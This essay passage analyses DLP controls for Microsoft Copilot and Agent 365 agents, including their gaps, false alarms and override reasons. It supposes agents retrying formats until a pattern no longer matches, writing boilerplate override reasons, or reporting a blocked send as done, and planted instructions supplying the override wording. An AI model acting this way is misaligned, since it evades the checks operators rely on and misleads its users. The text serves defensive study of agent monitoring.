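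The supported actions for Copilot don't include an override, so if a product number in a prompt looks like a tax number, the user has to remove it or do without an answer. The message shown when a prompt is blocked is slightly more helpful now that it can link to the employer's own compliance information (Redmond, 2026, *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*). Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* rates the effect of these rules on users as high, but gives no count of blocked requests.

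The DLP check also has large gaps. It reads the text that a user types into a prompt but not the files they upload with it. Hoitingh writes that uploaded and linked files were still unscanned in December 2026, and that most of the newly announced features enter public preview in January 2027. If the check refuses a table that an employee pastes, they could upload the same table as a file, possibly without realising that this avoids the rule.

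Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* points out that a DLP policy written for users and groups silently leaves out agents that act for themselves in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents. These agents' actions don't appear in DLP activity reports, so an administrator may wrongly assume there were no violations. A policy that includes an agent can block the agent's messages and shared files or just record them. The agent isn't notified of a block, and Microsoft tells the agent's owner to monitor the policy and work out how a block affects later steps.

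That is worse for completing tasks than even a bare refusal. An agent that thinks it has sent a report may tell its user so and wait for a reply that never comes. In the benchmark experiments where agents recovered from refusals, they could do so only because they knew that a call had failed.

Agent 365 also doesn't pass a file's sensitivity label on to new content that an agent creates from it, whereas flow control would. This avoids label creep, but a summary of a "Highly Confidential" plan starts without a label, so a rule based on that label won't stop the agent from sending it. A pattern rule might, but only if the summary contains something like a card number.

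### A different kind of false alarm

A DLP pattern raises a false alarm when it misidentifies data, for instance by mistaking a product number for a tax number. When a flow rule blocks a harmless action, the rule is usually correct about what the agent has read. It may stop an agent from posting a lunch menu because the agent has read payroll data, even though the menu contains none of it. Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention-Alert Classification Property for DLP Alerts on Purview Portal* (2025) describes how Purview reviewers can classify an alert as "true positive", "false positive" or "benign positive". Most unnecessary blocks by flow rules would be benign positives, meaning that the match was correct but the action was harmless.

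Removing these alarms therefore requires more precise tracking, such as hidden variables, or a decision to release the data. Better recognition of content wouldn't remove them. The two methods also miss different leaks. If an agent translates a secret memo into French, the label stays attached, but a pattern or fingerprint may no longer match. A flow rule can't identify the memo as secret if nobody labelled it, though a pattern could still detect a card number in it.

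Some DLP rules already restrict data by its origin. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview feature that prevents Copilot from using email from outside the organisation. It checks only the sender's domain, not the content. This is close to an integrity label and has the same drawback, in that a salesperson could no longer ask Copilot to summarise messages from customers. It is also cruder than a label that follows the data. If a manager forwards a caterer's email, the sender is internal, so the rule would let the caterer's text through. The feature is off by default, and Microsoft plans a general release in February 2027.

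When violations are rare, most alarms from flow rules are false too, however accurate the rules' labels are. In *Trident*'s tests, every run contained an attack, but only 6% to 9% of approval requests showed the attacker's call. If only 1 run in 1,000 contained an attack, and the agent asked for approval about as often in the other runs, only 0.006% to 0.009% of requests would show an attacker's call, far below the 4.5% in the email example. This comparison somewhat understates the share of useful alarms from flow rules, because the rules also catch secrets that an agent is about to send by mistake, and such mistakes may be much more common than attacks.

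### More actions, and reasons that cost nothing

An error rate that people tolerate for email could be unworkable for an agent. In the example, the detector flags about 2.1% of all emails, so an employee who sends 40 a day sees less than one alarm a day on average. At the same rate, a monitor that checked 2,000 of an agent's calls a day would raise about 42 alarms. Operators can reduce the number of alarms by checking only consequential actions, where flow-rule designs put most of their checks.

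Agents can also retry much more easily than people. A person whose email is blocked might give up or ask a colleague, but an agent that can detect the block can quickly try other formats until one doesn't match the pattern.

The requirement to give a reason for an override carries over least well to agents. Writing a reason takes an employee some effort and puts their name on the decision, and a manager can ask about it later. An agent can write a plausible reason for every blocked call with almost no effort, and nobody can hold it accountable. It could enter "Will monitor as recommended" thousands of times, and a planted instruction could supply the wording.

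If an agent gives a reason for overriding a block, flow control would attach the context label to that reason, as it would to anything else the agent writes. If the agent has read untrusted text, its reason is also untrusted, and accepting it would let untrusted data endorse itself. The reason has to come from a person or another trusted source, and the agent must not be able to answer for that person. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) studies a hospital system in which doctors override certain warnings with a password rather than just a click. A password would serve the same purpose for an agent's user only if the agent could neither read it nor use a stored copy.
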